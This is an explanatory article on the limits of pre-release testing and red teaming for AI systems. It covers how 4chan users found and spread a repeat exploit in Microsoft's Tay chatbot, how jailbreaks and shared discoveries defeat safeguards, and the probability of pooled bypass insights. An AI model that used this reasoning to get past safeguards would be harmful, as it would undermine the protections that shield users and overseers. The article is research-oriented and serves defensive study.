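# Why Testers Recruited Before Release Do Not Represent Organized Adversaries

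## Microsoft's Tay and the basics of pre-release testing

Pre-release testing means trying a system on recruited people, or on programs that stand in for them, before the public can use it. Makers of chatbots, rating systems and AI models do this to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. The method assumes that the people who take part, called the testing population, will behave roughly as the public later does. That assumption is weakest for organized adversaries, people who coordinate attacks on a system by sharing what they find, dividing the work or timing their actions together. An early, well-documented case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew after sixteen hours.

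### Tay's testing and its first day

Microsoft's research and Bing search teams built Tay to chat like an American aged 18 to 24 and to pick up language from the people it talked with. They started from the technology behind XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot in China. XiaoIce had 20 million registered users and had held more than 10 billion conversations (Neff and Nagy, 2016, *Talking to Bots*), so the company had some reason for confidence.

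Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). A case study from Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching program at the University of Texas, reproduces the passage on testing. Lee wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under various conditions, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience." Once the team felt comfortable with the results, it went to Twitter to reach a far larger group. In that passage, Lee doesn't say how many people tested Tay, how long the trials lasted, or in what ways the groups were diverse.

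The most detailed timeline of the first day comes from Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, who reviewed tweets and forum archives for the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 on March 23, a thread about Tay opened on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan whose regulars enjoy provoking people they consider mainstream. For almost six hours they goaded the bot more or less at random, with little effect. At about 16:50, a Twitter user accidentally found a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user dictated. At 16:55, somebody posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that they worked.

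The discovery also spread outside the forum because Tay's replies were public. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reported that Twitter users who saw others succeed joined in. Tay's account was soon posting Holocaust denial, racist slogans and insults aimed at the game developer Zoe Quinn. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets before taking the bot offline. By then, Tay had posted more than 93,000 tweets, according to Neff and Nagy. Microsoft turned the account back on a week later and quickly had to turn it off again.

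Lee wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay." He added that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a critical oversight for this specific attack. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that Lee did not specify the oversight.

The attack on Tay was perhaps only loosely coordinated in its first few hours. IEEE Spectrum's retrospective *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes a 4chan post that linked to Tay's account and urged readers to flood the bot with bigoted language. But Thomas found no sign that the people on /pol/ knew anything about how the system worked internally. They tried things until somebody elsewhere happened on something that worked, and then everyone knew about it.

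### The testers and their task

Lee's account is consistent with two separate failures. First, Microsoft may have recruited testers who were too unlike the attackers. A company that recruits for diversity usually has its intended customers in mind, so its panel can vary widely in age, background and taste and still include nobody with the habits of a /pol/ regular. Second, Microsoft may have asked the testers to look for the wrong problems. A stress test meant to make conversation pleasant leads testers to look for replies that are dull, confusing or rude, and gives them no reason to spend an afternoon trying to make the bot say something vile.

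These failures need different fixes. If Microsoft had recruited forum trolls but only asked them to rate how much fun Tay was, it would have had the right testers but given them the wrong task. Ordinary volunteers told to make Tay misbehave would have been less like the real attackers, but they might well have found this particular vulnerability, since the user who found it seems to have needed no special skill. Pay, time limits and confidentiality rules also affect what testers find.

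Neff and Nagy observe that XiaoIce behaved well on Chinese social networks, while Tay, which ran on functionally similar code, turned abusive within hours in front of American users. They attribute Tay's behavior to a group of organized users together with the culture of the platform. If they are right, Microsoft could learn very little about the users Tay would meet from XiaoIce's years of trouble-free use by millions of people. But the comparison is not controlled. The Chinese networks were less public, so anyone who coaxed an offensive reply out of XiaoIce had a smaller audience for it. Neff and Nagy also cannot say whether XiaoIce had the same repeat function, because they studied what people wrote about Tay and did not set out to explain its inner workings.

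### The case for blaming the engineering

Some of Microsoft's critics thought the choice of testers was irrelevant. Thomas disputed Lee's suggestion that the company had merely done too little testing against trolls, arguing that the repeat function was probably left over from development and that ordinary quality control should have found and removed it. A follow-up post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), traced a rule with the same trigger phrase to published rule sets for ALICE, an older open-source chatbot, and inferred that Tay's developers had reused such a library without clearing it out. If so, an engineer with a list of the commands Tay accepted could have found and removed the rule without a panel of testers.

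The blogger Davi Ottenheimer took a similar view in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). After looking at tens of thousands of Tay's tweets, Ottenheimer concluded that users had dictated almost all of the objectionable ones, so the popular story of a bot learning racism from Twitter was mostly wrong. Thomas at first believed that the dictated text also "poisoned" Tay's later conversation, but withdrew the claim the same day for lack of evidence. Thomas also acknowledged having no access to Tay's code or test results, so the leftover-rule theory remains an inference.

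Tay also lacked simpler precautions. In *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, Ingram (2016) wrote that Tay apparently had no automated filter on specific terms such as racial slurs. He quoted the AI expert Azeem Azhar, who suggested simple remedies: a blacklist of words, a narrower range of replies, or human moderation for the first few days. Sources inside Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, but nothing to stop people who set out to corrupt it. The chatbot designer Caroline Sinders noticed that Tay had prepared responses about Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, but none about subjects such as domestic violence or rape. Somebody at Microsoft had evidently considered hostile conversation, but not systematically. In *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, Sinders (2016) called it a gross oversight to assume that users would be polite,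 especially on Twitter.

Microsoft also had a precedent to learn from. A year earlier, as Ingram recalls, Coca-Cola had launched a bot to retweet messages from fans, and the publisher Gawker Media got it to retweet passages of *Mein Kampf*. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argued that software which learns from the public always has weaknesses of this kind, and that its developers should expect them even when they cannot predict their form. They considered having people monitor Tay through its first 24 hours the minimum of professional conduct. They reasoned that if staff had held back the offensive tweets, the attackers would never have learned that they had succeeded and would have lost their public platform.

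The engineering explanation covers most of the worst tweets but not all of them. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied with a sentence about totalitarianism and Hitler that nobody had dictated. When a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased the bot mildly about pop music, it replied with a remark about rape. Anyone might have run into replies like these, so a larger study of ordinary users might have exposed some of them before launch. Checking the command list would have removed the main weakness. Tay is therefore poor evidence that only a panel of hostile testers could have saved the product. The timeline is better evidence for a narrower point, that testers who never spoke to one another could not have shown Microsoft how quickly a crowd would share a weakness. The crowd took almost six hours to find this one and five minutes to share it.

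### Forms of pre-release testing

Software firms traditionally begin by having their own staff check a program against its specification, without involving the public. Four further kinds of trial bring in other people or give testers a different task.

In a user study, recruited people use a system as ordinary users would while its makers watch, measure or ask questions. These studies are good for finding where people get confused or bored and which bad outputs turn up in normal use. They rarely uncover faults that appear only when someone is deliberately trying to make the system misbehave.

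In a beta test, outside users try a nearly finished product in their own surroundings and report errors that the developers missed. They bring habits and combinations of actions that no specification lists. Miller and colleagues warn that beta testing suits fixed code, where a developer can trace a reported error to its cause and send out a correction. Software that keeps learning may have changed by the time the report arrives. Lee's remark that Microsoft expected to learn more from wider use suggests that the company treated the Twitter launch as something like a beta test open to anyone.

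A red team is a group of people who try, at the makers' request, to make a system fail or cause harm so that the makers can fix the weakness. The practice comes from cybersecurity. Nine years after Tay, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a paper on Microsoft's own experience, described it as emulating real-world attacks against end-to-end systems, meaning the complete product and not just the model inside it. SC Media noted that the Microsoft team's framework also records whether an exercise imitates an attacker or an everyday user. This addresses the task Microsoft set Tay's testers, but it does less about who the testers are, because an employee imitating an attacker is still an employee. There is also little agreement on what the term "red teaming" covers. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed industry cases and research.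 They accepted that the practice can be valuable, but judged that offering it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater."

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report weaknesses. It reaches people the company would not have thought to recruit. It is meant to find the weaknesses a skilled outsider would find with their own methods, and to give that outsider a reason to report them instead of using them. Many bounties run after release, and they count as pre-release testing only when participants get access before the public does.

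Any of these trials may consist of isolated testers, people who work alone and do not see what the other testers have found.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Tay's word filters and ready-made answers were simple safeguards, which are measures meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help. Current AI models have stronger ones, and trained refusal and safety classifiers are especially common. In trained refusal, developers reward the model during training for declining certain requests, so the refusal comes from the model itself. A safety classifier is a separate AI model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. An attacker has to get past both safeguards when a developer combines them.

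A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for only one question or a narrow set of them, but a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of blocked requests. This makes it much more useful to a group, since each member can easily copy the same text and apply it to a different purpose. Tay's repeat function was a built-in command, not a jailbreak, but it was similarly useful to a group because once one person had found it, anyone could use it to make Tay repeat any sentence they chose.

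### What makes adversaries organized

Organized adversaries differ from other people who misuse a system in four ways. They pool complete or partial discoveries, so others can build on them. They divide the labor, with one member looking for weaknesses, another writing instructions, and a third keeping up the supply of accounts. They use many accounts, which may belong to many people or to a few people running dozens each, so they can make more attempts and carry on when the operator bans some of the accounts. They also persist for weeks or months, returning after each fix.

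Few groups fully combine shared discoveries, many accounts, division of labor and persistence, and the crowd around Tay did not. Its members shared their one important discovery almost immediately and had plenty of accounts. There is little evidence that they divided the work, except that some users collected and shared screenshots. Microsoft took Tay offline before their persistence was tested.

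A lone skilled attacker can be persistent and run many accounts, but has nobody to share discoveries with. Exploring Possibility Space repeats the story of a developer who found that a homemade chatbot had turned racist within a day or two and traced the change in its logs to a single vitriolic user. A developer can hope to imitate such a person by hiring someone equally skilled. A mass of users who misuse a system without coordinating makes a great many attempts, but each person starts from nothing, and a trick that one of them discovers doesn't spread to the others. The line between uncoordinated and coordinated misuse can blur, as it did on Twitter, where strangers could copy a successful attack just by reading it.

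Adversary groups range from loosely to tightly organized. The loosest are volunteer raids, in which members of a community attack a target for a few hours or days out of anger or for fun, as happened to Tay and later to the Korean chatbot Lee Luda. Hobby forums, where people trade jailbreaks and improve on each other's versions, are less urgent but far more persistent. In paid markets, such as those for fake product reviews, people are motivated by money rather than enthusiasm, and brokers split the work among recruiters, writers and account holders. Criminal rings are the tightest, with fixed roles, a stock of accounts and an income that depends on regaining access after every fix.

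## Who tests before release, and under what conditions

Volunteer raiders, fake-review brokers and criminal rings are unlikely to enter a testing population as groups. Organizers decide where to recruit, whom to vet, what to pay, what to ask for and how long sessions last, usually based on cost, fairness or the testers' welfare. These decisions also exclude many organized adversaries, mostly as a side effect, and discourage the behavior that makes such groups effective.

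Feffer and Sinha sorted the red teams in six industry exercises into handpicked experts, crowds from work platforms or live events, and language models that attack other models. Experts usually had fewer limits on their time, and some worked with versions of a model that had no safeguards. Crowds had a fixed session or task. Most published red teaming is now automated. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and attack methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 relied on people. Automated attackers don't have to be recruited, but a person still has to write their instructions.

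### Recruitment and vetting

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail the crowd that Anthropic hired to test its early chat models. It included 324 workers in the United States, 307 recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to draw harmful replies from it. At every turn the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers did not know which of several models they were attacking. They produced 38,961 attacks and reported success in roughly 35 percent of them.

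About 50 of the workers made about 80 percent of those attacks, an average of more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else. The workers also differed a good deal in skill. Ganguli and colleagues found that the most prolific and most skilled workers had not distorted the main results, which concerned how hard each type of model was to attack. But that finding doesn't show how varied the attacks were. If 50 people supply most of the attempts, their habits and interests determine most of what the exercise covers.

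Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, none was aged 18 to 24, and about two thirds had a college degree. A labor marketplace also signs people up individually. Friends who already share a chat channel, a stock of accounts and a division of labor would have to join separately, and the task would give them no reason to use any of these.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did professional red teaming or worked closely with it, including company staff, outsourced testers and product managers. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Ren and colleagues found some of them through other interviewees, so the group can't be taken as representative of the profession. Still, it suggests that a regular on a jailbreak forum may have more practice than the professional who is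 supposed to anticipate their attacks.

Vetting narrows the population further. Partner institutes in 14 Asia-Pacific countries nominated the testers for the January 2026 Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, according to the *Challenge Report* (2026) from IMDA, the government agency that oversees Singapore's digital sector. More than 80 people with backgrounds in AI research, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology attacked simulated applications built for the event. Nomination ensures that testers are competent and that someone is accountable for them. It also excludes anyone who has no institution to vouch for them or who needs to stay anonymous, including all criminal rings and probably most hobbyists who trade jailbreaks.

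The Generative Red Team Challenge, held in August 2023 at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, admitted a much wider range of people. The organizers counted 2,244 participants, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Those interviewed for CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* included an 11-year-old and a security researcher who had spent twenty years competing in hacking contests. Some of the models were already on the market, so the event was only partly pre-release testing, but observers believed it was the largest public red-teaming exercise up to then. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, said that a company cannot do red teaming on that scale with its own staff and needs people from different backgrounds. A forum regular could have taken part, though what they could do there depended on the other conditions.

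Confidentiality was one of the conditions. The organizers did not tell participants whose model they were attacking, and the planned report was unlikely to compare the companies. "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like," said Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, one of the groups behind the event. Secrecy is common elsewhere too. Only three of the six exercises that Feffer and Sinha studied led to published examples of the harmful behavior testers found, and Ganguli and colleagues observed that most organizations have strong reasons to keep such results to themselves.

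There is a good case for keeping findings confidential, since anyone can use a published attack. But confidentiality means that a red team at one company often cannot build on what another company's red team learned last month, whereas members of an open forum can apply what they find in one product to another. Confidentiality agreements also exclude people who are unwilling to sign them. The October 2023 US executive order on AI described red teaming as often done in collaboration with developers, but people who intend to keep and use what they discover have no wish to collaborate.

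### Time limits

Participants at DEF CON had 50 minutes to try tasks of their choice from a list of 21, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organizers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) records over 17,000 conversations in two and a half days. That averages between seven and eight conversations per person. If everyone took one full session, participants spent a total of about 1,870 hours attacking the models, roughly what one person works in a year.

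Participants in the event sent in 2,702 submissions for judging, little more than one each. ITPro Today reported that judges accepted 76 percent of the submissions that showed faulty math and 61 percent of those that showed geographic misinformation, but 45 percent of those on legal misinformation. These figures show what a stranger can achieve in under an hour, but they are little evidence of how the harder tasks would go, because people with 50 minutes and a points table have good reason to start with the easy ones. Feffer and Sinha noticed the same tendency across crowdsourced exercises, where testers under time pressure kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce, so risks that take longer to exploit may have gone untested.

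Short sessions also end while testers are still learning. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, gave 20 people in South Korea 45 minutes each to draw prejudiced replies from commercial chatbots. Most failed at first, then improved quickly after their first success. They made 82 attempts, about four each, and rated 52 as successful. Fourteen of the 20 said the time was too short, and some were disappointed that they could not go on. None had tested AI for a living, but when time ran out they were behaving rather like hobbyists who have just found something that works.

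The crowd that attacked Tay took almost six hours to stumble on the bot's repeat function, so any one of those people would have finished a 50-minute test session with nothing to report. A larger crowd might have found it sooner.

Current exercises last from 30 minutes to two weeks, according to Feffer and colleagues. A capable team can try a great deal in two weeks, which may well be longer than a volunteer raid would last but is much shorter than the life of a hobby forum or a criminal business. A fixed end date also almost completely prevents one kind of persistence, which is coming back after the developer has repaired the weakness. Some companies do run several rounds and use the early results to decide where to look next. In a single-round exercise, the developer makes the repair after the testers have left, so none of them tries to get around it.

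### Pay and prizes

Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and found that they could finish at least two sets an hour, or one conversation about every six minutes. Workers earned more by finishing more conversations, and some saved effort by reusing one question with a word or two changed. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that the platform's pay encourages such strategies. The additional attacks enlarged the dataset, but Anthropic learned little from many of them.

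The released data also lacked some successful types of attack that Anthropic's own staff found when they attacked the models informally. No crowdworker had asked for harmful computer code, though part of the models' training data was code. Pay can't explain all of these gaps, since the instructions did not mention code, and Ganguli and colleagues thought that more testers with specialist knowledge might have tried it. But workers who earn the same for any attack have little reason to spend an afternoon devising an ingenious one.

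Organized adversaries have the opposite incentives. Failed attempts earn them nothing, and one method that keeps working may make up for weeks of failure. Flat fees therefore discourage testers from persisting with a hard target, even those capable of it. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of work by cybersecurity professionals. The larger fee buys more skill, but it still covers a set amount of work, and the professionals' livelihood doesn't depend on breaking into the system again the following week.

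Bounties and large prize competitions come closer to representing organized adversaries because they pay for results. DEF CON moved in that direction a year after the first event. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel that included the model's safety staff awarded cash to those who demonstrated a need for public disclosure about the model. These hackers were rewarded for findings that persuaded a panel, whereas attackers benefit from findings that stay useful, which often means ones the developer never hears about.

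### Instructions

Microsoft's user studies for Tay aimed at pleasant conversation. Ganguli and colleagues instead asked their workers to "make the AI behave badly," and otherwise left them fairly free. They told workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep each attack to one subject, and offered a few sample topics. This fixed the most obvious fault in Tay's testing, but any instruction steers testers toward some harms and away from others.

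Feffer and colleagues identified thirteen dimensions on which red-teaming instructions differ. Several concern the text: how specific the subject is, how long the instructions are, and whether they include examples and definitions of harm. Others concern the exercise, such as the testers' expertise, their role, the system under attack, permitted actions, time and other resources, payment, and whether everyone works at the same time. The last two are the required form of the results and the method of evaluating them. None of the thirteen concerns the kind of adversary that testers should imitate. This omission is curious because the US military first used the term "red team" in the 1960s for groups that modeled the behavior of the Soviet Union.

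To measure how much the wording of instructions matters, Feffer and colleagues ran a simulation with AI agents as the attackers. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers, including Anthropic's from 2022, and had a language model rewrite each one for three domains of harm (to autonomy, to the body and to mental health) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. For each set, an attacking model wrote 100 prompts and refined them against each of five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Everything about the attacker stayed fixed except its instructions. Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. After discarding responses that failed for technical reasons, they had 20,812 to analyze.

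The attack success rate, meaning here the share of attempts that reached a score of 6, changed with the instructions:

| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples of harm | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 18.7% |

Naming a very specific harm helped the attackers when the subject was psychological harm and hindered them when it was physical harm, perhaps because developers guard most heavily against requests that name a weapon or a poison. The domain of harm the organizers asked for mattered nearly as much as the model they tested. A typical change in domain altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in model.

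The evidence is firmer for the effects of domain and level of detail, which Feffer and colleagues assigned experimentally, than for those of examples and definitions. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so any other peculiarity of those texts could account for the difference. Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when they used a leading commercial model as the attacker and again when they used it as the target. It is uncertain how far the figures apply to people, who may skim their instructions, misunderstand them or get bored. The researchers say that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants.

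Even so, the simulation supports caution when any red team reports finding no problems. An exercise can't show that a system is free of harms that nobody asked the testers to look for. This matters especially for organized adversaries, because they receive no common brief. One member may want abusive content to post for fun and another may want help with fraud, and each can use a method that someone else developed for a different purpose. A red team whose members all follow the same instructions explores a narrower set of aims, even if they are as numerous and as clever.

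### Rules and access to other testers' finds

Among the human exercises listed by Feffer and colleagues, 16 placed no limits on how testers could attack and four did. Such limits tend to protect the system or its owner. The rules of one cybersecurity exercise, for example, barred its professionals from deleting data or knocking services offline, and required them to ask permission before doing anything more likely to cause harm than to be useful. Few companies would want to drop such rules, but they prevent testers from finding out what the forbidden actions would have achieved.

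The Singapore challenge isolated testers by design. Testers had three hours to extract a secret text, called a flag, from each simulated application. IMDA lists brute force and denial-of-service attacks among the forbidden methods, so testers could not win by sheer volume of attempts. The rules also prohibited sharing flags and collaborating. Each tester had different flags, so a copied one earned nothing. The first person to solve a challenge got the most points, and its value fell as others solved it. After the contest, the testers met to discuss which techniques had worked best.

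These conditions make sense in a competition, where organizers want to know who solved what and to award prizes fairly. They also reverse the incentive to share that exists on a jailbreak forum or in a raid, where a discovery becomes more useful as more people take it up. A contestant in Singapore who had solved half of a problem could not ask the other participants for the rest. The exercise could therefore measure what each invited expert could do in an afternoon, but not what 80 experts might have done together.

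It is less clear whether participants at DEF CON collaborated. They sat in the same room and could presumably talk, and neither CyberScoop nor the organizers' summary mentions a ban on helping one another, but neither mentions teams. CyberScoop describes individuals collecting points on a leaderboard, and a father and son who attacked different models. According to the organizers' summary, the winners received a graphics processor. With 50 minutes and a personal score, most people had little time to build on a neighbor's work and little reason to share their own.

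Testers seem to work alone in most exercises. Of the human exercises that Feffer and colleagues could sort by collaboration, 14 had people working individually and five used teams. One medical exercise had 12 groups of three to five people. Anthropic's crowdworkers worked alone. To support the reviewers who later rated a sample of the conversations through unpleasant material, Ganguli and colleagues set up a shared chat channel where they could ask questions and swap examples. They describe no such channel for the attackers.

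Some testers in the Korean study said that successful prompts from other participants would have helped them more than the generic templates they got from the researchers. Sharing those prompts would have spoiled the study as a record of what each person could draw from their own experience. Researchers often keep testers apart to get independent observations, but this prevents the sharing that distinguishes organized adversaries from individuals working alone.

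Feffer and Sinha's 2024 survey ends with a set of questions for anyone planning a red team. One is whether the testers' resources, including time and computing power, "realistically mirror those of the adversary." The list has no question about whether testers may see what the others have found, an omission that would hardly matter if the adversary worked alone.

### Testers who know the harm

Companies also have reason to recruit outside testers who don't resemble attackers, because their knowledge can reveal other failures. At DEF CON, Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts and culture nonprofit in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, a prominent figure in Oklahoma's early history. The answer praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans but omitted his role in passing Jim Crow laws. Most testers would not have noticed the omission, and a raider or fraudster would have had no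 reason to ask about Murray. Moreno was worried about students who might turn to chatbots because state law discourages teachers from covering such subjects.

The participants in the Korean study had a similar advantage. Kim and colleagues chose students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as inferior to those from prestigious universities in the capital. One participant who had worked as a private tutor had heard that local parents wanted only tutors from the prestigious universities, and built an attack around that experience. Outsiders can easily miss this prejudice because it looks like a fair judgment of merit.

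Interviews with practitioners suggest that ordinary testing often overlooks such harms. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or evaluate the prompt collections used in red teaming. They concluded that these practitioners tend to define risk without considering the setting, the type of interaction or the particular user. They connected this to the method's origins in security, where a threat means a hostile actor rather than an everyday experience. In China, Ren and colleagues found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. They put much of the blame on resistance and inertia inside the organizations, and recommended more research on users and red teaming throughout development.

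In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on 26 interviews and observation of three public events to make a broader case for involving the public. They argue that people who live with the consequences of a system should have a say in what counts as failure, and that the events also teach participants how such systems go wrong. But they point out that the public gets to judge only what companies have already built. A tester can then report that a product treats some people badly, though they have little say in whether the company should have built it that way.

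These are good reasons to recruit widely, but they have almost nothing to do with imitating a coordinated attack. Five experienced members of one jailbreak forum would model one kind of adversary rather well, though they would be a poor sample of the public. A company that cites the diversity of its testers gives evidence about the range of harms they could recognize, but not about whether the product can withstand a group that shares its discoveries.

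The two aims also call for different working conditions. Kim and colleagues received 117 expressions of interest and excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. They monitored the 20 participants for distress, offered a meditation break and let anyone stop without losing pay. Even so, distress rose sharply during the task and participants' regard for their own group fell, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Many also gained a sense of agency from protecting others like themselves. It would be hard to justify keeping such people at the task for weeks and rewarding them for persistence to make them more like a criminal ring. A company that wants both kinds of knowledge probably needs to run separate exercises, with different people and different rules.

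## The arithmetic of many attempts and shared finds

A panel of isolated testers usually has fewer people and hours than the groups it stands in for, and its members can't use one another's discoveries. Elementary probability gives a rough idea of how much each handicap matters.

### Hours of testing

Suppose each attempt to break a system succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. While np is much smaller than 1, this chance is close to np, so doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles it. As n grows further, the chance levels off as it approaches certainty.

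Suppose each hour of trying counts as one attempt, and people find a certain weakness on average once in 10,000 hours. A test of 1,000 hours, about half a year's work for one person, has a 9.5 percent chance of finding it. The participants at DEF CON in 2023, who spent at most about 1,870 hours in total, would have had a 17 percent chance. If members of the public spend 100,000 hours probing the system after release, their chance is 99.995 percent. The developer's test would usually miss the weakness and the public would almost certainly find it, even if the testers were as able and as hostile as everybody else.

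A defender who tests for far more hours than an attacker can still miss the bug the attacker finds. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who can spare 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender with ten million hours, 10,000 times as many, finds about 10,000 bugs but has only a 1 percent chance of having found the attacker's. Anderson's own figures for the defender, 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, are ten times too high for the inputs given.

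Anderson's argument depends on the program having many bugs that need separate repairs. If only one bug in 100 affects security, the attacker needs about 100 helpers, or other attackers with whom to trade discoveries. If one repair removes half of the dangerous bugs, as a better software tool sometimes can, the defender catches up quickly.

### What a clean test rules out

Developers don't know p in advance. When n attempts have found nothing, the usual way to estimate how large p could still be is to solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the value of p at which n attempts would find nothing 5 percent of the time. For small p the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no events, 3/n is an approximate upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, for the probability of the event.

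In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications for new keyhole operations. They advised using it when there were more than 30 patients.

If testers find nothing in 1,000 hours, the rule gives an upper limit of three finds per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be zero, or high enough for the public to make 300 finds in 100,000 hours. To exclude a rate of one find per 10,000 hours, the developer would need about 30,000 hours of testing without a find, or sixteen years of one person's work. To be equally confident that the public had less than a 5 percent chance of making one find in 100,000 hours, the developer would need 5.8 million such hours.

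Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses them all could still give harmful answers to about one such prompt in 174. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass the whole set 59 percent of the time. But Kaur also defends clean results against people who dismiss them. A model that fails on one prompt in 100 would pass all 520 only about once in 200 tries, so passing is good evidence against a failure rate that high.

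These limits assume independent trials, which red teams rarely provide. In Kaur's view, an expert who tries a hundred approaches, choosing each in light of the last, has run only one trial. A second trial would require someone else to start again without knowing what the first expert did. When attempts come in clusters of similar ones, statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are.

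This correction can be large. About 50 of Anthropic's crowdworkers made some 31,000 attacks in 2022. If the results of each worker's attacks had a correlation of 0.1, a value Kaur uses for illustration, those attacks would carry as much information as about 490 independent ones. With that correlation, the figure would never exceed 500, however many more attacks the same 50 people made. The correction is approximate, and the real correlation may be lower, but it shows why new testers can add more information than further attempts by existing ones.

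The rule of three also gives no bound on what people unlike the testers could do. Kaur points out that a clean result limits the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test, so applying it to real use requires some further reason to think those inputs will be similar. If the testers would never have thought of the right approach, thirty thousand hours of their work don't show what a jailbreak forum could do.

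### Pooling partial finds

Some weaknesses take several ideas to exploit. Suppose a bypass needs three partial insights, and each tester has a 5 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. A tester then finds all three with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. Among 200 isolated testers, the chance that at least one finds all three is 1 − (1 − 1/8,000)²⁰⁰, about 2.5 percent.

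If the same 200 people pool their finds, each insight needs only one finder. The chance that all 200 miss a particular insight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500. Without anyone being cleverer or working longer, the group therefore has all three insights about 99.99 percent of the time.

| Number of testers | Chance of a bypass if isolated | Chance if they pool |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.09% | 2.7% |
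| 20 | 0.25% | 26% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 79% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 99.99% |

Seven people who share everything are slightly more likely to succeed than 200 who share nothing. Small teams fall in between. If the 200 worked as 40 teams of five and each team kept its finds to itself, there would be a 37 percent chance that at least one team succeeded.

The advantage of pooling depends heavily on how many separate insights a bypass requires. If it requires only one, 200 isolated testers are as likely to find it as 200 who pool, and sharing only helps others copy it afterwards. If it requires two, the chance that at least one of the isolated testers finds both is 39 percent, and if it requires four, the chance of finding them all is about 1 in 800. Exploiting Tay's repeat function required only one insight, so sharing mattered only for spreading it.

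The example also assumes that people recognize a partial insight when they have one, report it, and read what others report. Real groups do all of this imperfectly. A company could in principle collect partial insights from testers who never meet and combine them itself, but a contest that awards points only for complete successes gives testers no reason to submit anything less.

The result depends even more on the assumption of independence, which can fail in opposite directions while the average tester's chance of having each insight stays at 5 percent. If 5 percent of testers have all three insights and the rest have none, then 200 isolated testers almost certainly include somebody who can do the whole job alone, and pooling adds nothing to the chance of discovery. If the insights instead belong to different specialties and no tester has more than one, isolated testers never succeed, however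 many there are, while the pooled group still succeeds 99.99 percent of the time.

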